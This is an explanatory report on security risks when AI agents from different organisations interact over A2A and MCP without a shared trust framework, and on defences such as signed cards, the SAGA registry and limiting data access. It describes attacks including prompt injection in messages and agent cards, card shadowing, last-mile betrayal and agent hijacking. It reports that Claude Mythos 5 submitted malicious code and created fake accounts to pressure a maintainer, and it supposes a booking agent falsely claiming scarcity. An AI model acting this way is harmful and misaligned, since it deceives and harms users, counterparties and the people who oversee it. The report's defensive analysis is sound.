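# AI agents without a shared trust framework: data leaks, malicious agents and defences

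## Agents that meet without common rules or proof of identity

An AI agent is software in which a language model plans and takes actions through tools, in a loop, toward a goal someone has set. The loop separates an agent from a plain chatbot. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute study for the Australian AI Safety Institute, describes how the model plans how to make progress, acts with its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. Ordinary software around the model, which engineers call the harness, turns the model's output into real actions, such as a web request or a payment, and feeds the results back to the model, mostly as text.

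An agent acts for a person or organisation, called its principal. An agent that acts for a different principal is a counterparty agent. A company can set common rules for its own agents, but agents that belong to strangers often have none. In such cases, the principals have no contract, neither agent can prove whom it acts for, and no one is in a position to punish abuse. An agent can then give away its principal's data, and a hostile counterparty agent can make it act against its principal.

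For example, a user gives a travel assistant access to a calendar, passport details, an email account and a payment card, and asks it to book three nights in Lisbon for no more than €150 a night. The assistant finds a small hotel that uses its own agent to handle bookings. The two agents have never exchanged a message. The assistant must reveal the dates and number of guests to get a price, then provide a name, card details and probably a passport number to book the room. It must also read whatever the hotel's agent writes back.

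Products on sale in late 2026 come close to this description. *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026) reports that two rival personal agents, OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, can reach their users' emails, logins and calendar events. Dots also browse the web, send email and buy things through whatever accounts the user connects. For about two months after launch, they came only with a $100-a-month plan. In December, OpenAI opened them to its $20 subscribers and, for the first time, to users in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026). Consumers can switch on a new agent without the risk review that companies usually require. Reid and colleagues note that consumers' agents have begun to appear as the "users" of companies' customer services.

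It is harder to establish how much traffic already runs between agents of different companies. Grannis (2026) writes in *Your agents are leaving the building* that company agents already collaborate with the agents of partners and suppliers, but this is a Google Cloud publication, and Google sells tools for such collaboration. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026 and found that few had deliberately connected agents to each other, even inside one organisation. Several of the cross-company cases they list still involve people on the other side. Pactum's agents negotiate for Walmart with human suppliers, and HappyRobot's agents negotiate freight rates with carriers that are largely human. An assistant that bargains with a hotel's agent is therefore more a near-future case than a typical one today, though assistants that act for consumers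 already exist.

### How agents exchange messages and tasks

A2A (the Agent2Agent protocol), one of the two protocols that come up most often, is an open standard that lets agents from different makers find each other, exchange messages and hand over tasks. The travel assistant would look up the hotel agent's card, a file that states its name, address, skills and login requirements, and send it a message. The hotel's agent could answer at once, or open a task, report progress and return a result later. Neither agent needs access to the other's model, memory or instructions.

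The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data. The travel assistant might use it to read its user's calendar, and the hotel's agent might use it to check which rooms are free. MCP includes controls that let users permit a tool for a single task or grant one-time access to sensitive information. But *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, cautions that the security of such controls depends on how carefully people implement them.

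These protocols let two strangers' agents talk without a custom-built link, but they don't establish whether the hotel's agent is honest or who pays if it isn't.

### What a trust framework supplies

A trust framework combines shared means of proving identity, agreed rules of conduct, and a way to enforce those rules and seek redress. Reid and colleagues compare it to aviation. A flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, and it is routine because both countries work within rules from the International Civil Aviation Organization. People who book hotels rely on booking platforms, card networks and consumer law in a similar way, mostly without noticing.

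Without proof of identity, anyone can pose as the hotel that an agent is trying to book. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* that agents of different organisations often lack a shared trust anchor, meaning a party that both sides trust to confirm identities. This allows impersonation and man-in-the-middle attacks, in which an intruder relays messages between two agents and alters them on the way, for example by changing the account number for a payment.

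Agents that share no rules can use the same word but disagree on what it commits them to. Reid and colleagues give the examples of a data field labelled "deadline" or "authorised". Neither agent notices the mismatch, because each acts on its own reading. The travel assistant might take "confirmed" to mean that a room is on hold until the evening, while the hotel's agent takes it to mean a sale with no refund. Without shared rules, it is also unclear how far an agent may bluff about having only one room left, and what the hotel may do with a guest's passport number after the stay.

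Rules are hard to enforce against agents because nobody can fire an agent or take it to court, and its identity may last no longer than the task. If a marketplace expels an agent, the same software may return the next day under another name, so reputation systems work only where identities persist. An effective penalty has to fall on the principal behind the agent, which requires knowing who the principal is.

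Redress matters because much of what two organisations exchange cannot be taken back. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that authorises its buying agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware. During several days of negotiation, the company notices that it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit in its own access system. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. The sale took place in an online marketplace, so the company can use the marketplace's dispute process. Between two strangers on the open internet there is no such process, and the buyer would depend on the seller's goodwill or on a court.

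Frameworks for agents are most developed in payments, where lost money can at least in principle be recovered. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which has run in Australia since January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks on both sides recognise that an agent, not the cardholder, made a purchase. It does not protect a passport number, and a refund does little to help once the wrong party has copied one.

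### Three levels of common governance

An agent shares more of a trust framework with some agents than with others. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into levels by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents have in common. A travel assistant can therefore be at one level when it talks to its own company's expenses agent and at another when it talks to a hotel.

| Level | What binds the agents | What the deploying organisation controls | What is out of its hands |
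|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation runs them all | Goals, permissions, choice of models, message formats, logs, tests of the whole system | Nothing inside the system |
| Federated governance | Several organisations accept agreed rules | Its own agents, human approval of large commitments, filters on outgoing data | The other side's design and settings, a complete log, tests of the whole system, reversal of a finished deal |
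| Open environment | No common authority | Its own agent's tools and spending, and the choice of whom to deal with | All of the above, plus who issues identities, what others must disclose, and any power to shut down a bad agent elsewhere |

When one organisation governs all the agents, the main worry is whether they work well together. An error can still spread between agents, but the organisation can inspect all the agents involved, tighten their permissions, or restore the whole system to an earlier saved state.

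At the federated level, that control ends at the organisation's boundary. The hotel's agent might run on any model, with any instructions, and the hotel keeps its logs. The shared framework can restore some control. It has two layers, an agreement that settles obligations, liability and disputes, and common infrastructure such as message formats and an identity system. The participants can write the terms together, or a mediating party can set them. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), the Australian government's summary of the study, lists a travel booking agent that handles requests from a known organisation as a federated case. The assistant's booking would also be federated if it went through a platform whose terms bound both the user and the hotel. The platform could require joint testing or a cooling-off period, which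 the user alone could not impose on the hotel.

In an open environment, no platform enforces common rules. If the assistant finds the hotel's agent at a web address, the agent's record of good behaviour is weak evidence that it is safe, because a patient adversary can build up such a record on purpose. Reid and colleagues conclude that the most reliable approach is to assume that any counterparty may be hostile, however cooperative it seems. They see two ways to act on that assumption. An organisation can restrict its agent to a narrow job with few tools, which suits a portal that answers standard questions. Or it can adopt voluntary standards, deal mainly with agents that can show they follow the same ones, and use public infrastructure such as identity registries to check. They call this second approach polycentric governance because it involves several independent authorities.

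Neither option suits the travel assistant well at present. Locking it down removes most of the reason for having it, and the infrastructure for voluntary standards is, in their judgement, still largely immature. A connection can also move from one level to another without anyone deciding it should. Suppose the hotel's agent, reached through a booking platform, sends a link and suggests continuing the conversation on another messaging service. If the assistant follows the link, the platform's rules and monitoring no longer apply, though the assistant's user may believe they still do.

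The three levels are an analytical scheme drawn from published research and conversations with industry. They show who can act on a given failure, but not how often it happens. Reid and colleagues say that real-world data on agent failures remains scarce.

### Why a secure connection does not make a message safe

Engineers have well-tested tools for connecting a customer's browser to a bank's server. Encryption stops outsiders from reading or altering the traffic. A certificate ties the server to its domain name, a login ties the customer to an account, and an access list determines which operations that account may request. Agents can and should use all of these tools, but a gap remains because the tools rely on an assumption about the program that receives the message.

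A conventional server runs instructions that programmers wrote in advance and treats incoming messages as data. If a customer types "transfer all funds to me" into the surname box, the server stores those words as a surname. Programs do sometimes confuse data with instructions. In an SQL injection attack, a database runs part of a visitor's text as a command. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately.

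A language model has no such partition. It receives its developer's rules, its user's request and the hotel's reply as one sequence of text, and its training determines which parts it treats as instructions. Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in what a model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. The Frontier Model Forum attributes this weakness to the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. In direct prompt injection, the person using the system types the malicious text. In indirect prompt injection, the text is in a web page, document or tool output that the agent retrieves. The Forum's brief gives the example of an email from an unknown sender with hidden instructions that make the recipient's email agent gather sensitive messages and forward them to the attacker.

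Suppose the travel assistant opens an encrypted connection to the hotel's agent and verifies its certificate. The agent offers a room at €140 and says that, to qualify for the flexible rate, the assistant should attach the guest's passport scan and any competing offers in the inbox. The message passes every conventional check, since the connection is private, the sender is the hotel, and the format is correct. But the model still reads the request for these documents and may comply.

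The certificate also does not establish who wrote the words. The hotel's agent might have copied that sentence from a guest review or a supplier's email. Ko and colleagues argue that conventional methods of tracking data by origin fail here because a model blends all its inputs in its internal calculations and the labels are lost. That is true inside the model, but the software around it can still label whole messages by source before the model reads them. Reid and colleagues list such tracing among the controls that a shared framework could provide.

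Some leaks need no injection. The hotel's agent can ask what the guest's budget is and how firm the dates are. An assistant trained to give helpful answers may reply in full, a tendency that researchers have since measured. Ko and colleagues warned that an agent that is harmless alone may leak secrets once an untrusted peer starts sending it messages. Their position paper describes plausible attacks and ways to measure them but reports no experiments. They urged the field to pause large-scale deployment until basic protections were in place, but personal agents were on sale by subscription a year later.

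### Three kinds of harmful counterparty

Attackers set up some harmful agents from the start. Such an agent might claim to represent a hotel that does not exist, or a real one it has no connection to. Checking identity catches an agent that impersonates a real hotel, but it does much less against a swindler who registers a new business, obtains valid credentials for it and signs every message correctly. The swindler's agent can also follow a pattern that Reid and colleagues describe as last-mile betrayal, in which an agent builds trust over a series of honest dealings and defects when the stakes are highest. For example, it might honour three cheap bookings and then cheat on an expensive one.

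Other agents belong to an honest operator but are controlled by an attacker. In this case the hotel is real, and its genuine credentials and good record now help the attacker. Prompt injection is one way to take control. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration in which the security firm Zenity Labs used an injection to make an agent built on the open-source framework OpenClaw set up a new chat connection. The agent then accepted Telegram messages from a bot that the attackers ran. Injection attempts are also common outside laboratories. One risk assessment of Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, counted 506 attempts in 72 hours, including 60 duplicate posts from a single actor. The count does not show how many agents obeyed. A hijacked agent can also pass the malicious text on to every agent it deals with. For the travel assistant's user, the one advantage is that the hotel is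 also a victim and has reason to help once it learns of the attack.

An agent can also do harm without an attacker or any harmful intent from its operator. During a cybersecurity test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The model had open internet access, and some safety filters were off. AISI (2026) reported no real-world harm. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulated replays, the model often continued attacking even in cases where, when questioned separately, it said the attack would harm real people.

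A hotel's booking agent has neither that task nor that freedom, and its lapses would more likely be commercial. For example, if the owner tells it to fill the rooms, it might falsely tell every enquirer that only one is left, which the owner never asked for and might be ashamed of. Reid and colleagues call the underlying problem a specification-execution gap, in which the principal commits to fair dealing but keeping that commitment depends on how the agent interprets its instructions at the time. Vetting the hotel's owner would not reveal the problem, because the owner intends to deal fairly. The evidence they cite for bad-faith bargaining comes from simulations, so how common it is in live trade remains unknown.

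The travel assistant may be unable to tell these cases apart. A request for a passport scan looks the same whether it comes from a swindler, a hijacked agent or an honest hotel's badly instructed agent. The request may also be legitimate, since some hotels have to record their guests' documents.

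## Checking who the other agent is and whom it acts for

Before the travel assistant answers a request for a passport scan, it can try to establish four separate things about the requester: which cryptographic key or web domain the message came from, which person or company is behind that key, what software is running at the other end, and whether it will behave well.

To sign messages digitally, the hotel keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Its software computes a signature from the private key and the exact text of a message, and anyone with the public key can check whether the signature matches the text. If it does, someone who holds the private key signed that text, and nobody has altered it since.

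To know whose key it is, the assistant needs an issuer, a third party that has checked the hotel's identity and vouches that the key belongs to it. This assurance is only as reliable as the issuer's check. It also doesn't establish which software the hotel is running, because the hotel can replace its model overnight and keep signing with the same key. Remote attestation is meant to address this by having a distant machine's hardware provide signed evidence of which software the machine is running, though no credential can guarantee good conduct.

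### A first contact over A2A

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, currently at version 1.0, defines no identity system of its own. It treats agents as ordinary business applications and relies on established web security to identify them. MuleSoft uses the protocol commercially. According to its *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026), the company moved its connector from version 0.3 to 1.0 in August, and its 2 November release still uses 1.0.

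The travel assistant first needs the hotel agent's card. It can fetch the card from a fixed path on the hotel's own domain, look it up in a catalogue, or use an address that someone configured in advance. A card from a catalogue is only as reliable as the catalogue's operator. If the assistant fetches the card from a domain, the domain's certificate confirms that the card came from there, but this helps only if the assistant started with the hotel's real domain. Certificate authorities, which issue the certificates, check that an applicant controls a domain, so a swindler who registers a lookalike name can get a valid certificate for it.

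The card must include a name, a description, a list of skills and an address to contact. It need not name the organisation behind the agent. If it does, the card's author enters that name in a text field.

If the hotel has signed the card, the assistant can check the signature. The card may arrive with different spacing or field order, and either change would break a signature computed over the raw text. Both sides therefore first convert the card to a standard form. They leave out the signature field and certain default values, sort the remaining fields alphabetically and strip the spaces. The assistant then fetches the hotel's public key and uses it to check the signature against the standardized card.

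A signature's header can include a link to the key needed to verify it. A forger can therefore sign a false card with his own key and link to that key, and the signature will verify. To prevent this, the assistant has to check that the link leads to the domain it intends to deal with, or take the key from its own store.

Next, the assistant has to identify itself. The card can list the logins that the hotel's agent accepts, such as an API key (a secret string that a server issues to its callers), an OpenID Connect login through another company's account system, or a certificate on each side of the connection. The assistant must obtain the credential outside A2A, so the protocol gives little help to an assistant that has never dealt with the hotel and has no API key from it. The specification's sample card accepts a Google login, which would show the hotel that the caller has a Google account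 but not that the account's owner wants a room.

The assistant sends a message with a credential attached, asking for three nights in Lisbon at no more than €150 a night. The hotel's agent checks the credential, decides by its own rules what this caller may do, and either answers or opens a task. The assistant attaches the credential to every later request too. The protocol defines signatures for cards but relies on the encrypted connection to protect messages. When the offer of €140 arrives, the assistant can be fairly sure that it came from the hotel's server, but it can't prove that to anyone else in a later dispute, because it could have written its log of the session itself.

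| Step | Required in version 1.0 | Recommended | Optional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a card | Every A2A server makes one available | Set a time after which stored copies expire | Name the organisation behind the agent |
| Connect | Encryption in production use | The client checks the server's certificate; TLS 1.3 or later | |
| Check the card | A client that checks a signature follows the fixed steps and rejects expired or revoked keys | The client verifies at least one signature before it trusts a card | Sign the card at all; keep a store of trusted keys |
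| Log in | The server authenticates every request against the requirements it has declared | Explain a refused login | Declare login requirements |
| Decide what the caller may do | | | Each operator sets its own rules |

Two companies can meet every requirement in this table even if one's card is unsigned and the other's client never checks for a signature. Software that supports signing doesn't necessarily prevent this. AG2, a toolkit for building agents, has separate settings for signing and verifying cards, and its *Card Signing* describes both as opt-in. If a hotel signs its card but an assistant's developer has left verification off, the assistant won't check the signature, so signing has no effect.

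### Copied cards and false cards

Client agents also use the card to decide whether a remote agent suits the task, according to the A2A Project's *Agent Discovery* guide. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide on the site of the foundation that hosts the protocol, notes that skills have no formal meaning in A2A. They are names, tags and examples, so a language model or the developer's routing rules must match tasks to agents. If a model chooses, the agent with the best-written card has an advantage, regardless of who wrote the card.

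Suppose the assistant searches a catalogue for small hotels in Lisbon. An attacker has copied a real hotel's card, with its name, description and skills, and changed only the address to which bookings go. The model gets two equally good cards, or only the fake if the attacker has displaced the original. If it picks the fake, it sends the guest's details to the attacker over a properly encrypted connection. Ghumare takes this attack, called shadowing, from an analysis by the security company Palo Alto Networks. According to AG2's documentation, a substituted card can also drop a login requirement or advertise capabilities that the real agent lacks.

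A signature exposes the changed address if the copy still includes the signature, but an attacker can delete it. Signing is optional, so an unsigned card is still valid. The assistant will notice the deletion only if it already knows that this hotel signs its cards or if it refuses all unsigned cards. Refusing them is safer but shuts out honest hotels that never set up signing. Old cards are a smaller problem. The signature header in version 1.0 has no mandatory expiry date, so a card the hotel signed last year, with an address it has since given up, can still pass verification as long as the signing key remains valid.

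Signing doesn't stop a swindler from inventing a hotel and signing its agent card with his own key. Ghumare advises verifying the signature and then deciding separately whether to give the work to the organisation behind the key.

Palo Alto Networks' other case, context poisoning, works even if the assistant never chooses the attacker's agent. The attacker puts a prompt injection in the card's description or example prompts, and the assistant's model reads it while comparing offers. Ghumare gives no figures for how often either attack happens, but both follow directly from how clients use the card, and neither takes much skill.

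*AI Agent Discovery* (2026), an Internet-Draft on how agents find each other, distinguishes between discovery before a task begins, using a fixed setting or file, and discovery during a task, when the agent looks for a partner because a need has just come up. A person can review a list of partners in advance, but nobody reviews the hotel that the assistant finds halfway through planning a trip unless the software around the model stops and asks. That software should also check the domain and key, because ordinary code can discard a card with the wrong domain before the model reads it, however well written the card's description is.

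### Four ways to anchor an identity

Without a common authority, each side has to decide whom to trust to vouch for the other. The options differ in what they link and in how quickly someone can correct a mistake.

| Anchor | What it ties together | Whom the checking side has to trust | How to withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web domain and certificate | A key and a domain name | Certificate authorities, and whoever controls the domain | The certificate expires or the authority revokes it; the domain's owner replaces the key |
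| Credential from a third party | A key and checked facts about its holder | The issuer and the care it takes | The credential expires or the issuer revokes it; the checking side has to look |
| Registry with contact rules | An agent, its user and the user's device | The registry's operator and the identity service it relies on | A user deactivates his own agent, or blocks someone else's from contacting it |
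| Signed web requests | A request and the operator that sent it | The operator's domain and its handling of keys | The operator removes the key; the receiving site stops accepting the operator |

**Web domains** are the easiest anchor to adopt because the hotel already has one. They work well when the user knows the hotel's web address from a past stay or a guidebook, but badly when the assistant has not encountered the domain before. An assistant may also keep using a card for some time after the hotel has withdrawn or replaced it, because the specification encourages clients to store cards and reuse them for a period that the server sets.

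**Third-party credentials** can show who the business is, which a domain doesn't. For example, a tourism authority could sign a statement that a given key belongs to a licensed hotel at a given address. *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), an Internet-Draft from February, proposes such credentials for A2A with selective disclosure. The issuer signs a hash of each fact, a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal the fact. The hotel's agent then reveals only the facts the assistant needs, such as the licence but not the owner's name, and the assistant checks them against the signed hashes. The hotel can add a fresh signature with its own key, so that someone who has only copied the credential can't use it.

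It is hard to know which issuers to trust, because a swindler can set up a fake issuer as easily as a fake hotel. The assistant therefore needs a list of issuers it accepts, and somebody has to maintain that list. Payment networks and licensing bodies could do this for their own trades, but an arbitrary stranger's agent may not have a credential from an issuer that both sides recognise.

**Signed web requests** help the hotel identify the assistant. In the Web Bot Auth proposal, an agent's operator publishes its public keys on its own domain and signs the requests that its agents send. Each request points to those keys and expires soon, so that an eavesdropper can't reuse it later. A website can then tell a genuine request from one that copies the operator's name. But the operator is usually the company that runs the assistant, not the traveller. If a million customers share one service,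 the signature identifies only the service, and the hotel still has to find out some other way whose booking it is.

Web Bot Auth and the two Internet-Drafts are proposals before the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The drafts on credentials and discovery come from individuals. Anyone may submit such a draft, which carries no endorsement and lapses after six months unless renewed. In August 2026, Reid and colleagues still counted agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure. Ghumare adds that A2A has no standard registry either, so organisations with many agents have to build or buy their own index.

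### SAGA, a registry with contact rules

The registry is meant to do more than the other three anchors. In *SAGA*, Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) built one and tested it with working agents. Its central service, the Provider, keeps a list of users and their agents and enforces each user's rules about who may contact them.

A user first registers with the Provider, which has an outside service confirm that the user is a real person. The user then registers an agent, signs its details and uploads a batch of public one-time keys. The matching secret keys stay with the agent. The user also writes a contact policy. In the paper's example, Alice's calendar agent may obtain 15 one-time keys, and any other calendar agent at her company may obtain 10. If more than one rule matches, the most specific one applies.

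To reach the hotel's agent, the assistant asks the Provider. The Provider checks the hotel's policy and, if the assistant qualifies, returns the hotel agent's signed details and a one-time key. The two agents open an encrypted connection, each with its own certificate, and use a Diffie–Hellman exchange to compute a shared secret. If the hotel's secret one-time key is *s* and the assistant's long-term secret is *a*, the public versions are *g*^*s* and *g*^*a*. Here *g* is a fixed number, and the arithmetic is modulo a large prime. Each side raises the other's public value to the power of its own secret, and both get *g*^(*as*). An eavesdropper who sees only the public values can't feasibly compute it. The hotel's agent encrypts an access token under a key derived from that secret. The token works only for this assistant, for a limited time and a limited number of requests.

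After that the agents talk directly, and the assistant returns to the Provider only when the token runs out. If *Q* is the number of requests per token, *m* requests cost

(round trip to the Provider + cryptographic work) × ⌈*m*/*Q*⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The cryptographic work took about 7 milliseconds. With agents in Asia and Europe, a Provider on the US West Coast and ten requests per token, SAGA added 0.165 seconds to tasks that ran from about 28 seconds to six minutes. Speed is therefore no reason to avoid it. A larger *Q* saves trips to the Provider, but it also gives a hijacked agent more requests before anyone checks again.

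Syros and colleagues ran eight attacks against SAGA. The attackers tried, among other things, to connect without a certificate, to use an expired token, to use a token issued to another agent, to pass off another agent's registration as their own, and to register copies of themselves. SAGA blocked seven of the eight. In the other, the malicious agent had a valid token, and SAGA let it talk until the token expired. This case matters most for the travel assistant, because a dishonest hotel with a proper registration would be in the same position.

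SAGA also gives less protection to the agent that starts a conversation than to the one that receives it. Contact rules apply to whoever starts the conversation, so the hotel can limit which assistants write to it. An assistant that writes to the hotel learns which registered user is behind the hotel's agent, but its own contact policy doesn't restrict the replies.

A user who notices abuse can quickly block the offender by adding a rule that denies them new one-time keys. But the routine check on a token covers only its owner, expiry and quota, so a token the offender already holds may keep working for a while unless the receiving agent also checks the updated policy. Users can't deactivate anyone else's agent, which prevents sabotage but also lets a known offender approach people who haven't blocked them yet.

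The contact budgets also have a loophole, because the Provider counts keys separately for each contacting agent. If a rule admits every agent at a company and one employee registers a hundred agents, each gets the full allowance until the hotel's supply of keys runs out. Registration makes these agents traceable to one user, but the recipient has to check for that. Syros and colleagues' claim that registration prevents Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many, is therefore too strong.

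All of this depends on the Provider following the rules, as SAGA's original design assumes it will. The design accepts that the Provider may watch who contacts whom, though a traveller might object even to that. In *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*, Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026), two of whom helped design SAGA, carried out attacks from inside a compromised Provider. Such a Provider could skip the identity check and admit users whom nobody can trace, give extra one-time keys to agents that a policy forbids, or ignore a request to deactivate an agent while claiming to have carried it out. It could also copy email addresses and passwords, and repairing the Provider later would not undo that leak.

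Running several copies of the Provider doesn't solve this alone, because the usual method protects only against copies that crash and not those that send false information. Laws and colleagues built a version in which a quorum of copies has to agree on each operation, and its throughput fell to about 1% of the original's for the most common kind of request. Faster versions look for misconduct instead of preventing it. Monitoring the Provider's network, host and database logs kept about 95% of the throughput, and having a few users' agents send test requests and check the answers kept about 85%. A mixed design uses the quorum only for the agents with the most privileges, and its delay can be as low as twice the original's.

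A more basic obstacle for two strangers is that both must have registered with the same Provider. Syros and colleagues say the design could extend to several providers, but someone would first have to design the protocols between them. They also assume that every agent has a public internet address, which an assistant on a phone usually lacks. SAGA shows in detail what a common authority for agents could do, but the assistant and the hotel would first have to agree on that authority.

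### Moltbook: a database error on top of missing identity checks

Moltbook, the social platform for AI agents, had neither signatures nor contact rules of this kind as a safeguard when its database was exposed. On 31 January 2026 the cloud security company Wiz told Moltbook's maintainer that anyone could read and change the site's data. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes how researchers browsed the site like normal visitors and within minutes found a database key in the code that every visitor's browser downloads. Publishing that key is normal with this type of database, provided the operator sets rules for which rows a visitor may read or write, but Moltbook's operator had not set them. The site's founder had said publicly that AI wrote all of its code.

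The exposed data included 1.5 million authentication tokens, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained working credentials for other services such as OpenAI's. Moltbook treated anyone with an agent's token as that agent, so a thief could post and send messages under its name and exploit the reputation it had built up. One exposed account had a score of more than 500,000.

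Write access was more dangerous than read access, because an attacker could have inserted a prompt injection into a popular post, under a respected agent's name, for thousands of other agents to read. After the first repairs closed off the sensitive tables, Wiz's researchers could still edit posts without logging in, and they changed a live one to prove it. Wiz had reported the original fault at 22:06 UTC, and the team had secured the last table by 01:00.

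Moltbook's database error was an ordinary one with an ordinary repair, but the repair left a separate weakness in place. The site had hardly any way to tell who its members were. Anyone could register millions of agents with a short script, because the site did not limit the rate of registration. People could also post as "agents" with a simple web request, and nothing checked whether an AI was involved. The database listed about 17,000 human owners for 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 agents per owner.

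Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". The numbers support the claim that people ran fleets, but they don't show how many of the posts people wrote themselves. An average of 88 agents per owner is also compatible with a handful of owners having registered hundreds of thousands of agents while most registered one. Either way, anyone who relied on the site's votes and scores couldn't rule out that a thousand approving agents belonged to one person.

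Signatures would have helped with part of this. If each agent had signed its posts with a private key that stayed on its owner's machine, a leaked database would have contained only public keys, and an intruder who rewrote a post could not have produced a matching signature. Signatures would not have reduced the huge number of accounts, since a script can generate a million key pairs as easily as a million names. Only a check on the owners would have limited that. Moltbook drew much attention over whether its members were really AIs, but that matters much less to someone who wants to do business there. The travel assistant can deal with either software or a clerk at the hotel, as long as it can identify which hotel will have to honour the booking.

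### Signatures in a year of changing cryptography

Card signatures, certificates and SAGA's tokens are secure only if nobody can forge a signature or work out a private key from a public one. The A2A specification gives an elliptic-curve scheme and RSA as example signing algorithms, and SAGA uses elliptic curves throughout. A large enough quantum computer could break both RSA and elliptic-curve schemes, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has issued post-quantum standards based on different mathematics.

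The move to post-quantum cryptography became more urgent in December 2026. On 2 December, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft, backed a US government call to speed it up. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in another joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had discovered mathematical flaws in part of the cryptography on which internet security depends. The flaws do not extend to NIST's post-quantum standards. The two companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, but they brought the move of their own systems forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

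The statement names no algorithms, so the public can't tell whether the signatures on agent cards are affected. An organisation that connects its agent to strangers now has two risks to plan for. The first is a forged signature, which does harm when someone relies on it, so new keys and algorithms protect every later contact. The second is that an eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic today and read it once the encryption is broken. Some data, such as a passport number, stays sensitive for years, which is a reason to upgrade the encrypted connection early and send less over it until then.

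A2A allows cards to move to post-quantum signatures gradually. A card may carry several signatures, each with a header that names its algorithm, so a hotel can add a post-quantum signature beside the old one. This protects assistants only if they require the new signature. The specification recommends that a client verify at least one signature, but if a client accepts either, a forger who breaks the old scheme can leave the new signature off.

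The label "post-quantum" also doesn't guarantee that a scheme is secure. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that researchers using the model Claude Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. No production system was at risk. But a developer who had built HAWK into an agent's identity would now have to remove it, which is much easier if the algorithm is a setting than if it is hard-coded in many places.

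## Limiting what the agent can reach and do

Even a correctly identified hotel can send a malicious message, so the travel assistant's user also has to limit how much harm such a message could do. The user can start by checking whether the assistant holds private data, whether it reads text that strangers can write, and whether it can send anything out. The software developer Simon Willison named the combination of all three the "lethal trifecta", and the Frontier Model Forum describes a corresponding rule that no agent should have all three properties at once.

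### The three-part exposure check

An attacker can steal data through an agent only if the attacker can get an instruction to the model, the model can reach something worth stealing, and the data can travel back to the attacker. For the email agent that forwards its owner's messages to a stranger, the Forum suggests letting it process mail only from trusted senders, restricting its access to the inbox, or letting it send mail only to approved recipients. Completely blocking any one of the three steps prevents the theft even if the injection fools the model, so this defence doesn't depend on training a model to recognise every attack.

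People most easily overlook how data can leave the system. When a program displays an image from the web, it sends the image's address to the server that hosts it. An attacker can get the agent to write stolen data into that address, and whoever runs the server then receives it, even if the agent has no tool for sending data.

The travel assistant has all three properties:

| Property | Where the assistant has it | Cost of removing it | A smaller cut |
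|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | Inbox, calendar, passport details, payment card | It cannot complete a booking | Give it only the dates and number of guests until the user accepts an offer |
| Untrusted text | The hotel agent's messages, web pages, emails from strangers | It cannot read the offer | Accept replies only as a price, a date and a room type |
| A way out | Messages to the hotel, email, web requests, payments | It cannot ask for a room | Send messages only to the hotel's address |

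Allowing the agent to send data only to the hotel stops a third party from collecting it, but doesn't help if the hotel itself steals the data, because the hotel is the approved recipient. Restricting the agent's access to private data is therefore better. One agent could negotiate without access to the inbox, while ordinary code stores the passport details and releases them only after the user agrees. This separation fails if the negotiating agent passes its notes as free text to another agent that can read the inbox and send mail, because an injection in the notes would then reach an agent with all three properties.

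The check also covers only data theft. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes how a simple prompt injection made an agent leak credit card data and book a trip for $0. Blocking outbound data would have protected the card data but would not have prevented the free booking, so harmful actions need separate limits.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy described the underlying fault in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), long before language models. Customers of the computing company Tymshare could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file for its debugging output. The operators had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. That directory also held the billing records. When one customer named the billing file for the debugging output, the compiler overwrote the records, because it had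 permission to change the file even though the customer did not.

A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable handle that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. A user who must give the program a capability instead of a file name can pass on only files they are already allowed to write to.

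Agents are easier to confuse than the compiler was, because any text they read can change what they do. Capabilities also protect agents less, because the model can choose which of its handles to use. If the travel assistant holds a handle to the inbox, the hotel's agent only has to send text that gets the assistant to use that handle.

The problem can spread from one company's systems to another's when an agent holds credentials for both. In *AI Security*, an article for the Cloud Security Alliance, Kolhe (2026) describes a hypothetical agent with access to a company's customer records in HubSpot and Salesforce. Someone hides an instruction in a HubSpot record, and the agent forwards sales data from Salesforce to an outside address. Both services receive valid credentials, so neither has an obvious basis for blocking the agent's requests.

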